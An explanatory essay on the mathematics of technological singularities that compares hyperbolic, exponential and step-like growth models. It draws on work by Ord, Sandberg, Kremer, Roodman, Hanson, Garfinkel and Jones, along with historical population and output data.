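# Can accelerating technological progress lead to a mathematical singularity, or only to a one-off step up?

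## What a mathematical singularity requires

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or control its course. In most versions of the idea, progress accelerates through feedback, because better technology makes it easier to develop still better technology. In recent versions, this feedback comes mainly from artificial intelligence (AI) that helps design its own successors. In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning. A growing quantity has a finite-time singularity if it would exceed every finite number before a particular date, and its curve on a graph becomes vertical at that date.

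Technological progress can accelerate a great deal without leading to a mathematical singularity. According to *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of economists' models, the Industrial Revolution raised the world economy's growth rate, its proportional increase per year, from near zero to something over 2%. If the growth rate rises once and then stays constant, the result is a one-off step up to faster exponential growth. For technology to head towards a mathematical singularity, the growth rate has to keep rising, and fast enough.

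### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation is enough to show the difference:

dx/dt = x^(1+ε)

Here x is the level of technology, on whatever scale, and dx/dt is the rate at which progress raises it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strongly the current level affects further progress.

At ε = −1 there is no feedback, so technology x grows linearly, by the same amount each year. At ε = 0 the yearly gain is proportional to x, so growth is exponential, with a constant growth rate and doubling time. When ε is positive, doubling x more than doubles the yearly gain. The growth rate, x^ε, then rises with x, and growth is hyperbolic.

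Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from x = 1 at t = 0 gives

x = (1 − εt)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/ε, and x goes to infinity at that time. This happens at t = 10 for ε = 0.1 and at t = 100 for ε = 0.01. Any positive ε produces a singularity, but a smaller ε produces it later. If ε = −0.1, the formula becomes the polynomial x = (1 + 0.1t)^10. It rises forever, but its growth rate keeps falling, and any exponential growth curve eventually overtakes it.

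Between t = 5 and t = 9, the straight line rises from 6 to 10, the polynomial from 58 to 613, the exponential from 148 to about 8,100, and the hyperbola with ε = 0.1 from 1,024 to ten billion. At t = 10 the hyperbola is undefined.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, solve the same equation for any starting level A₀ and get 1/(ε·A₀^ε) as the date of the singularity. A higher starting level brings the singularity closer, but whether one occurs at all depends only on the sign of ε.

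The sharp border at ε = 0 makes it hard to measure which side the world is on. Technology reaches infinity in finite time if ε = 0.01, but never does if ε = −0.01. At t = 5, the two curves are at 169 and 132, with the plain exponential between them at 148. Technology has by then improved more than a hundredfold, yet noisy data could still fit any of the three curves.

### Why shrinking doubling times can reach infinity

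Infinity at a finite date sounds like a trick, but doubling times make it fairly intuitive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Human engineers have long doubled the speed of computers at a roughly steady pace. Suppose that AI systems running on those computers take over the engineers' work. Each doubling of speed then makes the digital engineers twice as fast, so they need half as long for the next one. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third 6 months and the fourth 3 months. The total is

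2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each term covers half of the distance still left to 4, so the sum never passes it, however many doublings go in.

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time if each takes a fixed fraction q of the time of the one before, where q can be any fraction below 1, not just one half. If the first doubling takes D years, the total is D/(1 − q) years. For example, if the first takes 2 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 20 years. Hyperbolic growth follows this pattern, with q = 2^(−ε). At ε = 0.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so few observers would call the early doublings an explosion as they happened.

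However, doubling times can fall towards zero without producing a singularity. Suppose successive doublings take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. The sum of these times has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would never be completed. A million would take about 29 years and a trillion about 56. Ord's example of such growth is dA/dt = A log A, where A is AI capability. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date.

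Ord also derives a general test. If f(A) is the speed of progress at level A, then a small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A). There is a singularity exactly when these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total. A small change in the speed of progress can determine whether this happens. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares the speeds X(1 + log X) and X(1 + (log X)²). The first gives the solution exp(e^t − 1), which stays finite at every time t, while the second gives exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

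All of this treats progress as continuous, but feedback in AI happens in rounds, in which engineers or AI systems design a new model, train it, and use it to help build the next. Ord points out that each round adds only a finite amount, so capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. The length of a round, which he calls the generation time, must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough for the lengths to have a finite sum. If rounds have a fixed length, even a rule that would give hyperbolic growth in continuous time produces only double-exponential growth. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and I. J. Good's 1965 account of machines designing better machines does not by itself explain why they would shrink that far. This seems a strong argument against a literal singularity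 but a much weaker one against a long period of rising growth rates, since rounds could become much shorter before reaching a minimum length.

### Four outcomes that all count as acceleration

"Accelerating progress" can mean several things, four of which matter here. Technology may jump to a higher level and then grow at its old rate. Its growth rate may jump and then stay at the new value. The growth rate may rise without end while technology stays finite at every date, as in x = exp(t²), whose growth rate is 2t. Or technology may become infinite at a finite date, which is a finite-time singularity. In the table, every curve starts at x = 1. Both jumps happen at t = 1.5, and the singularity has ε = 0.25, so it occurs at t = 4.

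| Outcome | Growth rate | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 3.9 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in level (x doubles once) | 0.1 before and after | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Step in growth rate | 0.1, then 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Endless acceleration, x = exp(t²) | 2t | 2.7 | 55 | 8,103 | 4.0 million | 72 billion |
| Finite-time singularity, x = (1 − t/4)^(−4) | 1/(1 − t/4) | 3.2 | 16 | 256 | 2.6 million | none |

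Aghion, Jones and Jones call it a "Type I" growth explosion when growth accelerates forever but output stays finite at any given time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. *Economic growth under transformative AI* uses both names. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and uses the word "singularity" only for Type II.

A curve's height is a poor guide to whether it ends in a singularity. From about t = 1.2 until just after t = 3.9, the curve that ends in a singularity lies below exp(t²), which has no singularity, at one point by a factor of more than thirty. The difference shows in the growth rate. At t = 3.9, the growth rate of exp(t²) is 7.8 and rising steadily, while that of the singular curve is 40 and about to diverge.

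The same kind of event can also belong in different rows, depending on the economy around it. Aghion, Jones and Jones consider a one-time automation of a further share of research tasks. If human researchers remain hard to replace in the other tasks, and a fixed research effort yields slower proportional progress as technology advances, the automation raises only the level of technology. If a fixed effort instead sustains a constant growth rate, the same automation raises that rate permanently. Neither case produces a Type I or Type II explosion. Their simplest Type I example is an economy that automates all production of goods while productivity keeps improving at a steady rate. Their first Type II example automates all research, with a positive ε. Partial automation can also lead to a Type II explosion if it covers a large enough share of the tasks in production and research, and if machines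 can replace people easily enough that the tasks still left to humans do not hold back everything else.

### How the word came into use

The word "singularity" came to be applied to technology through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, which Sandberg quotes. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He gave no equation or date. He was describing the end of familiar conditions, which could happen on any of the steeper curves above.

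Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He expected smarter-than-human minds to appear between 2005 and 2030, and thought they would create still smarter minds in even less time. He gave no quantitative model. Sandberg suggests that a natural way to formalise the essay is as exponential progress in which new technology shortens the doubling time. He notes that this may or may not end in a singularity, depending on how the doubling time shrinks. Aghion, Jones and Jones read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion.

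They place the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the date at 2045, under Type I, and his own mathematics supports this. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each stage of technological evolution supplies better methods for the next, and success attracts more resources. In the simplest version, the pace of technology V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, so growth is exponential. Kurzweil then multiplies the rate of knowledge growth by computing resources that grow exponentially on their own. The result is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Sandberg asks why those resources should grow independently of knowledge, when more knowledge would presumably increase them. If resources rose even slightly with W, the exponent on W would exceed one and the model would have a finite-time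 singularity. Kurzweil had considered exponents above one in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but he found them hard to justify and doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, accuses Kurzweil of a plain mathematical slip. Kurzweil consistently calls the acceleration of evolution and technology exponential, although an exponential function has no singularity. A few pages after his chart of historical milestones he even explains correctly what a mathematical singularity is, using the example of a constant divided by a number that approaches zero, and does not notice that his own chart has that shape. Korotayev took one of Kurzweil's lists of milestones, which runs from the origin of the galaxy to modern science, and converted the gaps between events into a rate of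 events per year. The best fit was the hyperbola

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The fit explains 99.9% of the variation in the data. It gives about one major shift per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829, and it resembles the curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, with its infinity in November 2026.

Korotayev is right about the terminology, but a near-perfect fit to a list of milestones is weak evidence for any date. Extended forward, the fitted curve implies about one shift on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in 2027 and two in 2028. Korotayev does not expect that, and interprets 2029 as a turning point after which the pace begins to slow. Sandberg also warns that such lists overweight recent events, which people remember better and find more dramatic, and that their compilers can easily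 pick entries to suit the expected curve.

By the time Sandberg surveyed the field, the term had collected at least nine meanings:

- accelerating change, with technology growing exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the development of further tools
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still
- the emergence of superintelligence, meaning minds that surpass human ones
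- a prediction horizon, past which people today cannot foresee events
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, such as a society of artificial minds
- a complexity disaster, where growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability until a crisis forces a change
- an inflexion point, at which an S-shaped curve of progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down
- infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time

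Progress is a mathematical singularity only if it becomes infinite. Sandberg writes that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible", and names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe. Sandberg regrets the word "singularity" because it has led critics to assume that every version involves a real infinity and to dismiss them all as unphysical. By contrast, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes infinity in finite time as the least ambiguous definition available.

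### What remains in dispute

Sandberg reports an argument by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that a plausible model of knowledge must never reach infinity at a finite date or start from zero at a finite date in the past. Models with positive ε reach infinity at a finite date, and those with negative ε start from zero at one, as (1 + 0.1t)^10 does at t = −10. Only exponential growth, where ε = 0, meets both requirements.

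Sandberg replies that an abstract model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which mark where the theories stop applying, and nobody discards the theories because of them. This seems the better view, since an exponential model of a growing population also fails eventually, when food or space runs out, but is still the right model for the early stages.

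A hyperbola that breaks down before its singularity can describe very different histories, depending on when it breaks down. With ε = 0.1 again, the hyperbola reaches infinity at t = 10. If some limit stops technology at a thousand times its starting level, growth departs from the hyperbola near t = 5. People would see a burst of acceleration followed by a plateau, which over the long run is a step. If the limit is 10^20 times the starting level, growth follows the hyperbola until t = 9.9, and half of those twenty orders of magnitude arrive after t = 9. Ord makes the general point that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still fit over an enormous range of capability. The disagreement is therefore about how long acceleration can sustain itself before something stops it, and how far technology gets in the meantime.

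Whether a quantity reaches a singularity can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the average time an AI system runs between mistakes went to infinity on some date, the system would have become perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test. On a scale of percentage correct, the same event is a score of 100. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, after the physicists' term for an infinity that disappears under a different system of measurement. Taking logarithms neither creates nor removes a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite together. It does affect whether growth looks exponential, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line.

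Measurements over a limited range also can't confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. As Ord stresses, whether one lies ahead depends on the speed of progress at every level still to come. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, the quantity would follow exp(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite forever, even though the early data would look like the start of a singularity. Ord would still count a measured ε above zero as some evidence for an explosion, and would also consider whether ε is rising or falling and how short the rounds of improvement can become.

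## Whether past growth was one long acceleration or a few separate steps

Economic history is the longest available record for testing whether growth follows a hyperbola. World output took roughly a thousand years to double in antiquity, but only 19 years between 2000 and 2019. There are two accounts of how growth became so much faster. In one, the growth rate has climbed with the size of the world's population or economy for ten thousand years or more, along a curve that ends in a singularity. In the other, growth stayed roughly steady for very long periods and jumped a few times, most recently in the Industrial Revolution, which would make today's growth rate the result of a step.

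### The population curve that ends in November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The estimates typically lie within about 7% of the curve. The bracket reaches zero and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Time reported that year that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

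Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their population growth. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers behind the curve reasoned that a larger human population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. They let the growth rate depend on population and estimated the strength of the link from the data. The growth rate came out almost exactly proportional to population, which means an ε of about 1 in the growth equation. Each doubling then takes about half of the time left before the singularity.

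They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

For early October 2026, about five weeks before the forecast date, the formula gives a population of more than 1.5 trillion, compared with an actual population of about 8.3 billion. The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, planned for 12 and 13 November in Vienna, is to compare the forecast with what happened.

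### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed an economic mechanism for the curve. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so inventing something takes the same effort whether a thousand people benefit or a billion. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that, for most of history, better technology increased the population but not living standards.

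Let A be technology and p population. With a fixed amount of land, income per person is

y = A·p^(α−1)

where α is less than one, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Population grows until income falls to subsistence, so p ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer thinks a generous figure for 1 − α, the share of income that goes to land, is one third. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people. The two halves of the loop are

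growth rate of A = g·p

growth rate of p = g·p/(1 − α)

where g is inventiveness per person. The growth rate of population is proportional to population, as in von Foerster's curve.

The feedback loop between technology and population can continue even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If land's share is one third, the growth rate of population p is then proportional to p^(2/3). The feedback is weaker, but growth is still hyperbolic because better technology keeps adding inventors.

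Kremer checked the prediction against population estimates going back a million years. Some of these estimates are below, each with the average growth rate from its date to the next date in his full table.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
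| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population over the whole span, but not within the farming era. Between 300,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 3,000-fold and its growth rate about 4,600-fold. From 5000 BC to AD 1, population rose 34-fold while its growth rate less than doubled, and the growth rate at AD 1 was less than half of what it had been a thousand years earlier. The long-run fit therefore depends heavily on the earliest and latest entries in the table.

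Kremer also tested the mechanism on regions that had no contact with one another. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* recounts how the end of the last Ice Age, about 12,000 years ago, separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans re-established contact. As predicted, the Old World led in 1500, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came next, without boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone needles. The smallest case in the passage from Kremer quoted in Collins's *More people, more ideas* is Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land. Its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

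This is decent evidence that larger populations innovate faster, although there are only five regions, and large landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. It is little help in judging whether growth leads to a singularity, because the regions would come out in the same order even if the feedback from population to technology were too weak to produce hyperbolic growth.

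### Why the population curve broke

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The slowdown was easy to miss at first because population had been higher than the formula predicted. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were already 3.0 billion. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the predicted level in 1994. But by then the formula required growth of 3% a year, rising to 10% by 2017. The actual population fell visibly below the prediction around 2000, as *End of the world in 2026?* describes.

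People became richer and had fewer children, and food did not run out. Kremer shows how the feedback between population and technology can lead to this result. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so once technology improves quickly enough, income rises above subsistence. At first, more children survive, but at high incomes families choose to have fewer. Further progress then makes people richer without adding many potential inventors, and the feedback through population weakens.

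Human biology would have kept population from following the curve soon afterwards in any case. Population doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*. Under the formula, the doubling time would have fallen to 20 years by about 1987 and 10 years by about 2007.

The cause of this break is known and is specific to population, so the break doesn't show that every loop of this kind must break. Economic output, for example, can keep growing after families stop getting larger.

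### World output and the year 2047

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman tried to fit a hyperbola to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought output was a better indicator of how much a society can innovate than population was. His data, in 1990 dollars, run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

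A smooth curve leaves out wars, plagues and lucky inventions, so Roodman used a model in which output grows partly at random. The growth rate can rise with output, and each shock affects all later output. He fitted the model to the historical data and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy had exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had still not exploded by AD 5000. The actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

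In Roodman's fitted model, output is nearly certain to become infinite, though he had hoped that including randomness would make this only a possibility. Starting from 10,000 BC, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 100 million, and the median date at which it does is 1527. Starting from 2019, the chance that it never does falls to one in 10^69, and the median date moves to 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range accounts for random events and imprecision in fitting the model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

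Roodman's tests of his own model of accelerating growth found evidence for separate steps. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to one date and compared its forecasts with the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts based on data up to 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts used data that included the earlier growth. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than forecast, with four low results in a row. A growth rate that jumped in the 19th century and later levelled off would produce this pattern of errors.

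Recent growth has been slower than implied by the straight line that Roodman draws through the data on logarithmic scales. On that line, output reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies an ε of about 0.56 and growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of only about 3.7% a year.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. His equations treat progress as continuous, but real innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes to the model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow explosively or shrink. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects some sort of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI.

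That reading of the model is reasonable, but it makes 2047 much less interesting. An unstable system could shift sharply up or down at many different times, and the model's date has no special significance once its equations stop applying.

### Growth as a sequence of phases

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, modelled the same kind of history without a hyperbola. In his model, the economy grows exponentially for a long time until a faster way of growing takes over. His preferred fit has three phases:

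| Phase | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous phase | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | at least 9.2 so far |

Hanson's preferred fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was doubling in about 15 years when he wrote, because it treats the Industrial Revolution as a slow transition that was still only half complete, with growth due to keep rising. His other fit adds together four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year phase has no obvious historical meaning, and Hanson suspects it only smooths the transition to industry.

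The average error is 1.7% for the preferred fit and 1.8% for the other, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the advantage of the phases, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The preferred fit has also matched later growth poorly. Output took 19 years to double after 2000 and showed no sign of approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, so the version with a final doubling time of 15 years is closer to what happened.

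One argument for a hyperbola is that growth accelerated gradually after 1500. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings of world output from AD 1 took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. If growth had jumped from one constant rate to another, the doubling time would have stayed the same within each period and changed abruptly between periods.

But a small, fast sector inside a large, slow economy can produce the same gradual rise without any feedback. Suppose 99% of an economy doubles every 900 years and the other 1% doubles every 15. Total growth starts at 0.12% a year and reaches 0.5% after 50 years, 2.3% after 100 and 4.2% after 150, before levelling off near 4.6%. For over a century the economy appears to be accelerating along a hyperbola, but each sector grows at a constant rate, and total growth rises only because the fast sector becomes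 a larger part of the economy. World output from 1700 to 1975 could have followed this pattern as industry spread from a few countries to the rest.

In richer countries, growth per person also looks more like a step. Jones estimates in *Growth Over the Very Long Run* that income per person in the United States grew perhaps tenfold over 125 years, or about 1.8% a year. Roodman also notes that growth per person in industrial countries was stable over the previous century. If growth had been hyperbolic, it would have sped up in these countries, which were developing most of the new technology.

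### How much depends on guesses about the ancient world

Knowing whether growth was already accelerating before about 1500 would help us choose between the two accounts, but the evidence for acceleration that early is very weak. Many of the figures come from *Atlas of World Population History*, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled early estimates "out of the sky".

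Ancient output figures add almost no independent evidence. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence before 1800, so economists estimate output mainly from population. Kremer used the population figures from the *Atlas* directly, and Hanson used them indirectly, through the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output. Roodman's series begins with the same 4 million people in 10,000 BC as Kremer's. Where these studies agree about antiquity, it is partly because they rely on the same guesses.

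Whether Kremer's population table shows acceleration depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1 and on the starting date. On his figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500, so growth accelerated. If the true population at AD 1 was 255 million, 1.5 times his estimate of 170 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed. Growth also slowed if the first period starts in 5000 BC, because on his original figures population then doubled about every 980 years up to AD 1, faster than in the next fifteen centuries.

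The evidence for separate phases is also weak further back. Hanson's steady growth among foragers depends on three population figures: about 10,000 people 2 million years ago, 500,000 people about 750,000 years ago, and 4 million people in 10,000 BC. His genetic source concludes only that the evidence cannot rule out exponential growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

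Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. He examined several of these datasets, including archaeological ones that he believed economists had not analysed before, and found very little support for the claim. Most of the datasets showed no clear hyperbolic pattern, and the best-grounded ones were weakly in tension with the claim. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found that Kremer's model might no longer predict hyperbolic growth with more recent data for one of its key parameters.

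Garfinkel concludes that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the history of growth at least as well as a long hyperbola. He thinks nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times, so he does not claim to have established the one-off transition.

In a reply to Garfinkel, one reader accepted most of the criticism of the data but argued that if the ancient figures are useless, they can't count against the hyperbola either. The reader still saw an obvious acceleration over very long periods and another in the centuries with decent data. A single accelerating process also needs fewer assumptions than three separate growth rates with two jumps between them. The reader distrusted the archaeological series as well, because they rely on radiocarbon dating of remains, and changes in how people lived could alter what they left behind. A noisy hyperbola can easily produce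 local spurts that look like separate phases.

The reader is right that bad data cannot refute the hyperbola, and right to penalise models with many adjustable numbers. But the simplicity argument assumes that one process drove growth from the first farms to the factories, which is the point in dispute. Another respondent to Garfinkel warns that every curve fits if a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error. This respondent doubts that fancy mathematics gives more insight than a verbal argument when the data are this bad.

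Garfinkel has the better case on the period before 1500, because changing one number within its plausible range can reverse the trend. Growth did accelerate after 1500, but either one long acceleration or a few separate steps can explain that.

### When a series of steps adds up to a singularity

The two accounts are closer than they look, because steps can themselves add up to a hyperbola. Suppose every phase lasts m doublings and each phase grows k times faster than the one before. If the first phase has a doubling time of D, it takes mD, the next takes mD/k, the one after that mD/k², and so on. The total time is

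mD·(1 + 1/k + 1/k² + …) = mD·k/(k − 1)

As with Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times, the sum is finite, here for any k above 1, so output reaches infinity at a finite date.

For example, the doubling time might start at 15 years, with each phase lasting eight doublings and each jump making growth 60 times faster. The first phase would then take 120 years, the second 2 years, the third 12 days and the fourth about 5 hours. All the phases after the first would take about two years in total. If each jump made growth only 10% faster, the whole series would take 1,320 years, but growth would still reach infinity.

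Seen from far enough away, such a staircase is a hyperbola. The growth rate rises by a factor of k every m doublings, so on average it is proportional to x^ε, with

ε = log₂(k)/m

In Hanson's preferred fit, growth sped up about 250-fold after 8.9 doublings, then about 145-fold after another 7.6. Both speed-ups give an ε of roughly 0.9, close to the value von Foerster found for population. Anyone who expects Hanson's pattern to continue forever is therefore predicting a singularity, as is anyone who extends the smooth curve.

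Hanson considers it quite unreasonable to expect an endless series of ever faster phases, but thinks one more jump is plausible. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that a jump as large as each of the last two would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. He thinks machines that could do most human mental work might cause such a jump.

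Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that if every jump multiplied the growth rate by the same factor, the series would lead to a mathematical singularity, and proposes that the factors shrink instead. In Hanson's figures for the general reader, growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming and 60 with industry. If each factor is about a quarter of the one before, the next is 15, which would cut the doubling time to about a year. Another jump, by a factor of about 4, would cut it to three months. If the factors then level off at 1, growth stays exponential at that rate, and output is finite at every date.

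Shrinking jumps can still lead to a singularity if they shrink slowly enough. Suppose the jumps multiply the growth rate by 2, then 3/2, then 4/3, and so on. The lengths of the phases, relative to the first, are then 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This series has no finite sum, so there is no singularity. If each factor is squared, the jumps are 4, 9/4, 16/9 and so on. They still shrink towards 1, but the relative lengths of the phases are now 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so output reaches infinity in a finite time.

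Longer phases can also prevent a singularity. If each phase has k times as many doublings as the one before, and each doubling takes 1/k as long, then all phases take the same calendar time, and infinitely many phases would take forever. Hanson observes that each past transition between phases took less time than a single doubling in the old phase. If that continued, all the transitions together would add only a finite amount of time. But if new technology always needed some minimum time to spread through the world economy, there could be no singularity, just as there could be none if Ord's rounds of AI development had a minimum length.

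### What one industrial revolution can show

The Industrial Revolution shows that a growth rate can rise many times over and stay high. World output had been doubling roughly every 900 years, and within a few centuries it was doubling every 15 to 20 years. Someone in 1700 could have predicted that growth would never be much faster because it had been slow for thousands of years, and they would have been wrong. The steady growth of recent decades likewise can't rule out another jump.

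We can't tell from a single jump, however, whether jumps get larger or smaller, or how many doublings separate them, and the sum depends on both. Adding the agricultural revolution makes two jumps, and their sizes, 250 and 60, fit both a shrinking series and random variation around a constant factor. The estimate for the first jump also depends on the worst data. Hanson's forecast of when the next phase should begin is therefore imprecise. In his preferred fit, if industry lasted for as many doublings as one of the earlier economic phases, the next phase should have begun in 1976 or 1996, depending on which earlier phase is used. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans, the date is 2072.

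The slowdown since the 1970s is some evidence for a step. Roodman cautions that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, so this one could be a pause of a century or so. But in hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so doublings are a fairer measure of a pause than years. By that measure, the modern slowdown is already about three times as long as its closest ancient parallel, the first millennium AD. World output has doubled about twice since 1975 without its growth rate rising, while on Kremer's figures, population grew by only 56% in the first millennium, about two thirds of a doubling.

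The acceleration paused because rich societies have few children, so growth no longer creates new inventors at the rate it once did. Kremer's loop could restart if something else that produces ideas, such as machines that do research, grew along with output. The historical curves don't show whether such machines are possible or how productive they would be.

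## Whether better tools outpace harder problems

Each advance in technology gives researchers better tools and more knowledge, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements and leaves the harder ones. If these benefits outweigh the growing difficulty by enough, a fixed number of researchers can make progress faster and faster. Otherwise, research effort has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady.

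### The ideas production function

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model that allows for both effects. At its centre is an ideas production function, an equation for how quickly research improves technology:

dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and S is research effort, for example the number of researchers, in units that make any constant factor equal to one.

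The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them pursue the same discoveries.

The exponent 1 − β gives the net effect of earlier discoveries, which help researchers but leave fewer easy discoveries to make. At β = 1 the two effects cancel, and a researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology whatever its level. When β is between 0 and 1, researchers with better technology add more in absolute terms but a smaller percentage. When β is above 1, they add less even in absolute terms. The help from earlier discoveries keeps up with the growing difficulty in percentage terms only if β is zero or negative.

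Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = S^λ · A^(−β)

If the research workforce S is fixed, this is the equation used earlier to distinguish linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth, with ε = −β. Technology therefore reaches a singularity if β is negative, grows exponentially if β is zero and grows ever more slowly if β is positive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this last outcome "fizzling out". They also caution that the strength of the feedback may change, so technology could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

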